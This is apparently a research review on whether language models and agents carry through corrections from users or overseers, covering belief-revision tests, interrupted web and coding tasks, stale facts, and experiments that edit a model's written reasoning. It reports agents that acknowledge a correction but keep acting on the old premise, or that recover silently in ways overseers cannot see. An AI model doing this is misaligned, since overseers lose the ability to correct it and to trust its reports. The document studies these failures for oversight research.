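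In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) gave three such models 150 multiple-choice questions and supplied the evidence for the right answer only late in the process. The models answered 41.3% correctly with nothing blanked out, 55.6% with only the answer blanked out, and 96.7% with both the answer and the reasoning blanked out. A second attempt alone wasn't enough, since models that redid everything without the evidence answered only 33.6% correctly.

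This comes close to comparing a local patch with a full revision. A model that reconsidered only its answer tended to rebuild the old one from the reasoning it had kept. Blanking out only the words that most affected the decision gave at most 70% accuracy, compared with 99% for blanking out everything. On questions without answer choices, removing the reasoning helped two of the models greatly and the third hardly at all. Removing the reasoning also removed a defense against false evidence. When Liao and Li supplied such evidence, models that had redone everything followed it 90.0% of the time. Most agents run on models that write from left to right and can add a new argument after the old one, so they may do better than these figures suggest.

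If old reasoning is the problem, an immediate correction should be easier to use. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) had algebra software check equations as three open models wrote them. When an equation was wrong, the software deleted the few words that followed, reported the mismatch and let the model continue. The average deletion ranged from 1.4 to 15.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) across the models, so very little could have depended on the error by then.

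With these corrections, 21–51% of previously wrong answers with a detectable error came out right, though some would have done so on a second try anyway. Across all answers with a detectable error, the share that came out right was 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points higher with corrections than without. An immediate correction helps, but many models still either can't repair the step or make a mistake elsewhere. The software also checks each equation in isolation, so it would pass a correct calculation based on the wrong headcount.

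*Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect of timing. Researchers split math problems in two and inserted the second part, which supplied missing information or corrected an error, while the model was already working. They added it to both the original prompt and the reasoning. When it came early, accuracy was close to what the models achieved with the whole problem from the start, but accuracy fell as the delay grew.

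### Withdrawing a premise in logic problems

In a long math problem, a model may accept a correction and then make an unrelated mistake. It has fewer chances to make one in a short logic problem.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test of this kind. In one example, a model first reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. The model then reads one of two further statements. "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library" suggests a condition that may not hold, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late. "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library" only adds another reason to go, so the model should keep its first conclusion.

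Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and scored each by averaging its accuracy on cases where the conclusion should change with its accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. The best scored around 50%. A model that always answered "may or may not" would also score 50%, as would one that drew the right first conclusion and never revised it. Models that were better at revising conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them, and asking models to reason step by step hardly helped.

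The expected answers in Belief-R are open to dispute. In strict logic, the first two statements still imply that the woman studies late, even after the sentence about opening hours is added. Belief-R's answers are based on what most people conclude, so a model may lose points for taking the statements too literally.

*DeltaLogic*, by Dhanda (2026), avoids this by making small edits whose effect on the answer is known. A model reads some premises and labels a statement true, false or uncertain. It then sees an edited set of premises and labels the statement again. The edit adds support for the statement, removes support, adds a fact that defeats it, or adds something irrelevant. The model doesn't write out any reasoning; the software takes whichever label the model gives the highest probability.

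| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Right before the edit | 30.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| Right after the edit | 40.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| Kept an answer that should have changed | 40.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Changed an answer that should have stayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Answered "uncertain" after the edit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

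The two rows on keeping and changing answers count only problems that the model got right before the edit.

The two larger Qwen models kept their old answers. The smallest answered "uncertain" to everything, which made it look better at revising than it was, since "uncertain" is the right answer when support disappears. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was the best at revising, but it sometimes fell back on "uncertain" and sometimes changed an answer that should have stayed the same. Given the number of problems, the 10% rate for that last error must be one answer out of ten, which shows that the error happens but is little evidence of how often.

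The type of edit mattered more than the averages suggest. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time an edit added support, and wrong every time an edit removed support or added a defeating fact. An overseer who withdraws a headcount is removing support, so the model failed on the edits that most resemble a correction. It failed even though Dhanda gave it the new list of premises, so it did not have to work out which ones were left.

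Two other tests extend this to longer series of changes, though the results given here come only from their abstracts. *ReviseQA*, a workshop paper by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, adds and removes facts and rules over several turns and finds that models often fail to stay logically consistent. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models against standards from the AGM theory in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually satisfied the success postulate, meaning they accepted the new information. But over repeated revisions, they kept beliefs that the new information had removed and dropped others that it didn't affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

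### Do newer models do better?

Whether a model uses the correction depends partly on whether it reasons before it responds. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations about invented things with invented names, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Many of the rules in these conversations had exceptions, just as penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. After each new fact, the model indicated whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it.

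Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B did 67 percentage points better on facts that supported its current answer than on facts that invalidated it. With reasoning turned on, the gap almost disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, tested as a standard model, correctly gave up a "yes" in only 3.5% of the cases where a new fact had invalidated it.

However, reasoning did not guarantee that a model would revise its answer. GPT-5-mini, which does reason, recognized that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of such cases but revised its answer in only 20.3%. This resembles an agent that acknowledges a correction without using it. The recognition may also be shallower than it looks, because Gemma-4-31B's success at recognizing a weakening fell from 97.0% to 26.4% when the researchers asked about the fact's effect before asking whether the conclusion held. They didn't report results for GPT-5-mini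 with the questions in this order.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that, for five of the nine configurations they measured, confidence in the right answer fell as the number of steps between the changed fact and the conclusion grew. The effect was modest, and GPT-5.1 showed the opposite. This suggests that a correction may be less likely to reach conclusions many steps from the mistake, such as the total in the event budget. Irrelevant facts misled mainly the weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer in 36% of those cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in fewer than 1%.

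Stronger models from later in 2026 have had less testing of this kind. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured whether evidence counts for more when it comes first. The effect was small, equivalent to changing the odds of a claim by about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14% for Claude Opus 5. This is encouraging, since a model that fixed on its first impression would show a larger effect. But the test did not include withdrawing any evidence, and the models had not done any work that depended on it.

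Some models find the information they need to revise an answer but still give the old one. *SteerSearch* (2026), by Thakur, Liao and colleagues, describes a search model that has identified the Harlem Globetrotters as a player's team when the user asks how many countries the team has played in. The model may look up the right information and still answer the earlier question. Qwen2.5-3B, trained to search on questions that don't change, answered 42.9% of one set of questions correctly when it received each question whole, and 19.2% when the researchers split the questions into a series of interruptions. These interruptions change the request rather than correct a false premise, and the model is small.

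A similar failure occurred in a much stronger model. In a case from *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of agents that work with maps, Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether someone could complete a trip, including a 20-minute meeting on the way, within 56 minutes. It first calculated that the trip would take 50 minutes. Then it found a traffic alert that added 12 minutes, recalculated the total as 62 and explained that the trip would take too long. But it left the trip marked as feasible in its decision field.

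Most of the tests above would count that case as a wrong answer, because they grade only the final answer to one problem. They can't distinguish a model that never used the update from one that used it everywhere except in the last line. They would also miss a file or message that still follows the old premise when the final answer is correct. Wu and colleagues chose single problems because tools and changing surroundings would have made the timing of an interruption harder to control.

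## What do agents do when a user corrects them partway through a task?

In tasks that involve more than a single reasoning problem, an agent also has to apply the correction to what it has already done, such as a half-filled form or an edited file.

### Corrections on websites

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on realistic websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map service. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a later message that fixed it by adding a missing requirement, correcting a wrong detail or removing an unwanted requirement. Together, the request and the message meant the same as the original task, so the original rules for judging success still applied.

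The researchers first let each agent carry out the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. Then they replayed the run, stopped it 60% of the way through, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They measured success as SR(k), the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly within k actions of the message. These are the eventual success rates when the message corrected a wrong detail:

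| Model | No correction | Correction at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.6% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.4% | 17.6% |

Agents that didn't receive the correction almost always failed, because they were working on the wrong request. When agents did receive it, most of the successes came within about ten actions, and success rates then leveled off. The correction made less difference when the user dropped a requirement. In those tasks, Opus satisfied the final request 30% of the time without being told about the change and 52% of the time after being told.

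Messages that added a requirement hardly changed the number of actions, but they made every model write more. The average increase ranged from 38 tokens for Qwen3-235B to 1,699 for Haiku, and nearly all of Haiku's increase came from tasks it failed with or without the message. When a message corrected a detail, five of the six models wrote less than they did when left with the wrong request, while Mistral wrote 1,146 tokens more.

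InterruptBench is better at showing whether agents use a correction than whether they carry it through. Zou and colleagues say their interruptions "do not invalidate progress already made", so an agent usually had little to undo. The comparison runs included only the flawed request, so they don't show how many tasks Opus would have completed with a correct request from the start.

In one failed run, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent had already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point on the map site. The user then said that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the routes before it answered.

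Late corrections were the hardest to use when models were reasoning about a single problem, but the results here are mixed. Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42% when the message came 80% of the way through instead of 20%, but Opus's rose from 47% to 57%. The researchers conclude that late messages hurt the weaker models more, though the evidence for this is thin because their published figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

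### Corrected details and changed tasks

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) does compare corrected requests with requests that were right from the start. The researchers turned problems from four existing tests into conversations. They had GPT 5.1 divide each problem into a task, such as finding a restaurant, and its details, such as "in Brooklyn". Then they built the conversation backwards, so that the user's last message completed the original problem and the original answer was still correct.

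In the earlier messages, the user could hold back a detail, give a wrong one and correct it later (New York, then Brooklyn), or start with a different but related task (finding a restaurant before booking a table). The main experiment used two changes of each kind, six in all. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the whole problem in one message and then after the six changes:

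| Model | Math | Database queries | Search | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
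| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The math problems came from GSM8K, the database questions from BIRD-SQL, the search questions from BrowseComp+ and the coding problems from SWE-Bench Verified. The scores of zero on the coding problems are a poor measure of understanding, because agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their tool calls, mostly on looking through files. Most models could make up to 100 calls per message.

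The researchers also tested each kind of change separately. For GPT 5.5, the results were:

| What the user did | Math | Database queries | Search | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole problem at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Held back two details | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrected two details | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Changed the task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Made all six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

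Correcting details alone had little effect on GPT 5.5's scores. It got four more of the 200 math problems wrong and three more of the 100 database questions, and it solved two more of the 50 coding problems. Changing the task lowered its scores more, at least in math and database queries.

This is good news for an overseer who wants to write "260, not 200", but answers to these problems are easier to revise than an event plan. A model can solve a short math problem again from scratch, without working out which parts of its earlier answer still hold. The coding problems are closer to real work because the agent may already have edited files to fit the wrong detail. However, the tests check only the final code.

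The number of messages doesn't explain the losses. In math, GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-message conversations and 87.5% when Tack and colleagues repeated messages to bring the total to seven. It scored 82.0% in seven-message conversations with more changes.

A model could fail because it can't identify the user's current request, or because it can identify the request but still acts on an earlier one. To distinguish these causes, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request after each message. It was right 96% of the time after two corrected details and 82% of the time after two changes of task.

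GPT 5.5 then received one of two kinds of reminder as it worked on the database questions. The first asked it to list the conditions that still applied before answering. The second stated those conditions for it. In one conversation, for example, a user asked for a list of bank customers and then wanted a count instead, and the second kind of reminder stated that the customers should still be female, born before 1950 and from the Sokolov district. In conversations where the task changed, stating the conditions raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 75%. But no type of conversation reached the 80% it scored when given the whole problem at once. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from errors in carrying out the request, even when the model has a correct statement of it, though the remaining gap is small for a test of only 100 questions.

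GPT 5.1 scored about the same in math with reasoning before each answer (82%) as without it (83%). In DERELAB's logic conversations, by contrast, turning on reasoning nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-32B.

### Corrections to code

Users often correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to log their work publicly. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

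Pushback includes rejected work, reports of broken code and changes of mind, so only some of it corrects a false premise. The researchers used a small model to label the messages, and in a check of 100, its labels matched people's on 79 when the only question was whether a message was pushback. Developers who threw away everything the agent had done left no log, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing.

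Interruptions were especially common just after the agent had finished a plan and before it had changed any code. The tool call made at this point accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. If the user corrects a premise then, the agent has much less to revise. Corrections didn't always work. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user's correction, and it never checked its assumption.

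These counts don't show how far the agents carried each correction. *StateWise* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring this. It audited 100 sessions of the same kind and found 40 likely chains of failure in which an agent reused information that no longer applied, leading to a failed task, a user correction or an unsafe change.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) has the most direct evidence on local patches. The researchers looked for false claims in coding agents' reasoning that had caused defects in the agents' code. Just before an agent submitted its work, they sent it a message correcting one such claim. One agent had wrongly assumed that a program should run a second check after every failed check of a firewall rule, when only some rules needed it. After the correction, the agent removed the unnecessary check and completed the task.

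Most corrections did not lead to a completed task. In runs with several false claims, correcting one claim led the agent to fix the linked defect in 91 of 102 cases but to complete the task in only 9. In runs with a single false claim, the agent completed the task after the correction in 12 of 80 cases. Agents originally changed a median of 101 lines and typically altered 13 lines in response to the correction.

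A small edit can be a full revision if only a few lines depended on the false claim. Correcting one false claim also can't be expected to repair defects caused by another, and some defects didn't correspond to any error in the reasoning. The experiment shows that agents respond narrowly to corrections, but not how many dependent parts they failed to update.

Telling an agent exactly what failed doesn't solve this either. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, agents that failed a stage received a report of the failure and up to two more attempts. They got everything in the stage right in 15.4% of cases.

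The newest models complete many more tasks when they get more rounds of feedback. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 72 tasks in which a simulated user reported bugs over several turns. The researchers ran tests after every turn, including tests of features that already worked. GPT-6-Astra had completed 12.5% of the tasks after one turn and 81.9% by the eighth. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 80.6%.

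But the simulated user chose what to say next after seeing the test results, so it found what was still wrong. An overseer of a long task would want the agent to do that. The simulated user's feedback could also be vague or mistaken about the cause of a bug, as real users' feedback often is. On a scale where 1 means finishing every task in the first turn, GPT-6-Astra scored 0.656 with a user who was clear and right about the cause, and 0.580 with a more realistic one.

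### Deciding what to keep

When a correction arrives, an agent has to decide which of its earlier results it can still use. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels and filtered them by location, then by rating. The user now says they would rather be near the airport. The result of the rating filter is now stale, even though the rating requirement hasn't changed, because the agent applied it to hotels in the wrong place.

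Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can correctly decide which results to reuse by looking only at each step's own requirement. The result of the same rating filter would be valid in one plan and stale in another, depending on whether the step before it had changed. In one test, models judged each step of 188 small artificial plans by its own requirement alone. GPT-4o reused 30 stale results. GPT-4o-mini reused none, but only because it reused no results at all, which is over-revision. When Chowdhury also told GPT-4o whether the steps feeding directly into each result were still valid, it reused only two stale results.

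The models made no such errors when they only had to identify what the user had changed and software marked everything that depended on it. These were older models working on artificial plans, and the software already had a complete record of the dependencies between steps, which an agent doing real work often lacks.

Old messages can hinder an agent even when it has the right results. Chowdhury also had GPT-5 continue 120 simulated tasks after a change. When it kept both its earlier results and the full message history, it passed 11% of the time, no better than when it restarted. When it kept the results but received a fresh context stating what it had done and what remained, it passed 52% of the time. Removing the old messages may have helped, but the list of remaining work may also have helped, since the agent no longer had to compile one itself.

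*SWE-Residual* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that take over another agent's unfinished code. All the agents inspected the earlier changes, but they tended to treat those changes as defining the task and left the errors in them in place. For three of the models, runs that kept more of the earlier work succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often than runs that kept less. No user corrected the agents in this test, though a corrected agent also continues work that contains errors. Harder tasks may also have made the agents both keep more of the earlier work and fail more often.

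### Changes that the user never points out

In the tests of corrections so far, the user says what is wrong or what should change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which the model has to notice for itself that an earlier fact no longer holds. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg without saying anything about cycling. An assistant that then plans their commute should not suggest cycling.

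The test has 400 such scenarios, embedded in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new statement is about the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines a second, so the model has to carry the change through to the second fact.

The researchers probed each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that assumed it did, and made a request that mentioned neither fact but depended on the new one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall:

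| | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7% overall. Even Gemini, which usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, tended to accept the same fact when a request assumed it was true. An agent may therefore confirm that the headcount is now 260 when an overseer asks, but still order food for 200.

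Systems often found the new information but still answered incorrectly. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, which stores notes from conversations and retrieves them later. For the direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but still answered incorrectly in 56.1% of those cases. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old note that the evidence contradicted, but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. The researchers' prototype, which re-examined related notes as each new one came in, raised the same underlying model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

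Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one request, the user asks for a bike maintenance plan as if they still ride every day, but a bike can need maintenance while its owner recovers. The user also never says that anything has changed, so the scores probably understate how well these models would handle an explicit correction.

### What a right answer can hide

An agent can also reach the right answer without showing that it noticed a mistake. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, started with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions by looking up facts. The researchers removed one search result that the answer depended on, or replaced it with a wrong or irrelevant one. They then let the agent continue with accurate tools, without telling it about the error.

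Across 3,175 runs with three models, agents still gave the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they gave the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in only about a third did they do both. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when well-written evidence was false. The choice of model mattered most, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94–98% of cases, depending on the test condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%.

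When an agent recovers silently, an overseer can't tell whether it found and rejected the false evidence, reached the right answer by another route, or already knew it from training. If the agent also copied the false fact into a note or an email, nothing in its answer would prompt the overseer to look there.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, agents worked around an outdated instruction, usually within a few tool calls, and delivered working code. None corrected the instruction file or suggested in its final report that someone should. The task hadn't asked them to, but the next agent to use the file would find the same outdated line.

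A wrong answer can also leave it unclear how the agent handled the correction, as in the tests on single problems. An agent that ignored the user's message gets the same score on InterruptBench as one that only overlooked a field in a form. In the event plan, the total would be $20,000 whether or not the agent had cancelled hall A.

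## If an overseer edits the written reasoning, does the answer follow?

An overseer can open the agent's notes and change 200 to 260 instead of sending a message. This only works if what the agent writes next depends on the notes. If the agent is working from the original request instead, the edit will have little effect.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it produces the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced the usual test, which cuts a model's chain of thought short or puts errors into it, then checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, an overseer can't correct the answer by editing the reasoning. Most later studies use a version of this test. Many of them insert errors, whereas an overseer would be removing one, so their results don't apply directly to corrections.

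### Editing a form that the model has filled in

When someone edits a model's ordinary reasoning, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate work into a decision. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item on a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. If an experimenter changes one item from true to false, the grade should fall by one.

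The other three tasks are similar. In a fact-checking task, the answers to yes-or-no questions determine whether a claim is supported. In another, the model writes a query that tests a statement against a table. In the third, it traces a short program line by line and gives the output.

The researchers edited the rubric, checklist, query or trace and put it back as the model's own unfinished response. The model then had to write only the final grade, verdict or output. It still had access to the original material, such as the student's answer or the program. The edits were either corrections of the model's mistakes or counterfactual edits, which put an error into work it had got right.

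For one student, Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model correctly lowered the grade to 6. For another student, it marked four items true but gave a 6, contradicting its own rubric. When the researchers substituted the correct rubric, with two items marked true, the model gave a 2.

Let C(m) be the decision that the rule gives for a completed form m. The researchers calculated two scores:

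- F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's original decision equals C(original form).
- F_Strong is the share of cases in which this is true and the model's new decision also equals C(edited form).

F_ID − F_Strong is the share of cases in which the model's answer matched its own form but did not follow the edited one. In the chemistry task, for example, Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own rubric 83% of the time and both versions 70% of the time, a gap of 13 points. F_Strong understates how often models follow edits because it leaves out cases like the student whose grade went from 6 to 2, where the model followed the edit but the original grade didn't match the original rubric.

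Across 12 models, the average gap was about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. It was smaller for table queries, but there the models' answers seldom matched their own queries even before an edit. These are F_ID and F_Strong, in percent, for the three largest models:

| Model | Chemistry rubric | Fact-checking | Table query | Program trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 75 | 85 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 66 → 24 |
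| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 → 64 | 81 → 59 | 47 → 35 | 60 → 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83 → 70 | 45 → 10 | 66 → 56 | 74 → 16 |

On program traces, the gap was 58 points for the largest Qwen model and 13 for the smallest. Somov and colleagues think the stronger models worked out the output directly from the program. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If an experimenter changes the trace to y = 7, the edited trace implies an output of 14, but a model that works directly from the program will still get 8.

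8 is correct for the program, so it's hard to fault the model for ignoring the edit. The same behavior causes trouble when the overseer knows something that the original material doesn't contain. If an overseer changes the headcount in an event agent's notes but the original request still lists 200, the agent may recalculate from the request. It seems safer to change the figure in both places, as *Asynchronous Reasoning* did with its updates.

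The models also followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, so it was easier to disrupt a right answer than to repair a wrong one. The difference was clearest for chemistry rubrics and table queries, and smallest for fact-checking. One might expect the opposite, since a corrected form agrees with the rest of the context, unlike a sabotaged one. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers could only correct forms that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder. A correction could also change several entries at once. Still, the result is discouraging for overseers, who would mostly be making corrections.

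### Instructions and tools

Telling the model to trust the edited form helped only sometimes. The researchers added a warning that someone might have altered the form and said that the form took priority over the original material. The strongest version called the form "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that only compliance counted. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry rubrics but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Llama-3.1-8B got worse on the rubrics and better on fact-checking. Some larger models gained more. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 59% to 75% on fact-checking, but Qwen3-235B stayed at around 15% on program traces. Training models to follow edited forms worked better on some tasks, as a later section describes.

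A tool that applied the rule helped much more. The model only had to copy the edited form into a request, and the tool returned the decision, so the model no longer had to count the rubric items or work out the program's output. The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. Some small models struggled even to copy the form correctly, and Gemma-2-2B still had a gap of 26 points on the rubrics.

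This suggests that the original failures had more than one cause. On the rubrics, models may have accepted the edit and then miscounted. On the program traces, the tool seems to have helped by stopping models from working out the program's output themselves. But with the tool, the answer could be no better than the form. Average accuracy on the table task fell from 49% without the tool to 28% with it, presumably because a model that wrote a bad query could no longer give the right answer.

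In an event plan, a spreadsheet formula plays the same role as the tool. If a formula calculates the catering cost from the headcount, changing the headcount will change the cost whatever the agent does. But the choice of hall will change automatically only if someone has written down the rule for choosing it.

All the models were open, and the researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' separate reasoning mode. The models also had to give the decision immediately after the edited form. A model that could reason about the form first might miscount less often, but it would also have more chance to question the edit.

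### Putting an error into a chain of thought

Most agents write ordinary sentences instead of filling in forms. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly using at least three steps of reasoning. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model was continuing its own text, so it had no new turn in which to start again from the question.

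Each continuation could end in one of three ways:

- **Bypass:** the model carries on as if the altered step weren't there and reaches the right answer.
- **Self-correction:** the model points out the error and reaches the right answer.
- **Error propagation:** the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

The researchers used grade-school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects (MMLU), and a collection of harder reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). These are the results for 21,238 continuations:

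| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any changes | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

The harder the test was for the model, the more often it followed the error. However, the tests also used different kinds of errors. In GSM8K, the researchers had changed numbers and operations, and in the other two they had added false claims in words. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of error, they tried both types on GSM8K and on a difficult arithmetic task from BBH. The error propagation rates were:

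| Type of error | GSM8K | Difficult arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error had more effect on the harder task. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and type of error for 0.8%. The second figure probably understates the importance of error type, because the model treated the difficult arithmetic as a separate level of difficulty, and error type mattered a great deal within that task. Comparing subjects within MMLU gives cleaner evidence, since the question format and types of error were the same throughout. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

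The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Haiku sorted the continuations. Among those that had not propagated the error, the share it classified as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

Error propagation is easier to identify because the final answer is wrong. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether it had occurred. In a random sample, they put the rate at 24% for BBH, where the automatic labels gave 44%. Some of that overcount came from right answers that the software had marked as wrong. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the three tests stayed in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller.

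Jia and Mu also tried to control which outcome occurred. They could partly predict it from the model's activations, identifying error propagation with up to 86.2% accuracy. But adding the corresponding pattern to the activations while the model was writing hardly ever changed the outcome. A combination of eight patterns did better, changing 14 of 57 cases of error propagation at the strongest setting.

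### When ignoring an edit is a good thing

Bypass is a good outcome when the edit is an error, because the model keeps the right answer, but when the edit is an overseer's correction, bypass leaves the old conclusion in place. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, since the researchers only put errors into reasoning that had led to right answers.

If the effect of difficulty also applies to corrections, overseers should find it easiest to influence a model on tasks it does badly. The model most needs help on those tasks, but it would also be most likely to follow a wrong correction on them.

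Training a model to reason may make it less responsive to both errors and corrections in its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had such training, propagated 16.8% of errors on BBH, compared with 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Checking for mistakes would explain the lower rate, but it might also lead the model to reject a valid correction, as in the self-doubt that Wu and colleagues observed.

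In *Deep Interaction* (2026), a person fixes a wrong step in a model's reasoning and the model continues from there. In preliminary experiments, the model sometimes wrote the same wrong steps again because the edited text was still so similar to the original. The paper proposes having another model reword the corrected reasoning before the first model continues.

On some tasks, though, models follow edits very reliably. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models invented facts about things with invented names. To answer a question, a model had to look up one fact, use the result to look up another, and so on for two to six steps. The researchers replaced the result of one step with a different name, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They knew exactly which answer should follow from the replacement, and Qwen3-4B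 gave it in 88.2% of 873 cases. (Changing the activations for the same step, which a later section covers, produced it in 76.9%.)

These edits were easy for the model to follow because it couldn't have learned the facts in training, each step needed only a simple lookup, and no later text remained that contradicted the edit. An agent correcting an event plan would have to make more complicated judgments, often with its old conclusions still in its context.

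### Following the reasoning or copying the answer

A model can also appear to depend on its reasoning when it is only copying the answer stated at the end. Worked solutions to math problems often finish with a line such as "The answer is 24." If a researcher alters the end of a solution, including that line, and the model then gives a wrong answer, it may only have copied the altered line.

The main objection to many tests of edited reasoning is that the model may copy the answer stated in the edited text instead of following the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. When Garcia inserted errors into the last third of solutions to GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line from the same solutions and repeated the test, accuracy fell by only 4 points.

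Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems for each combination. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer this often:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

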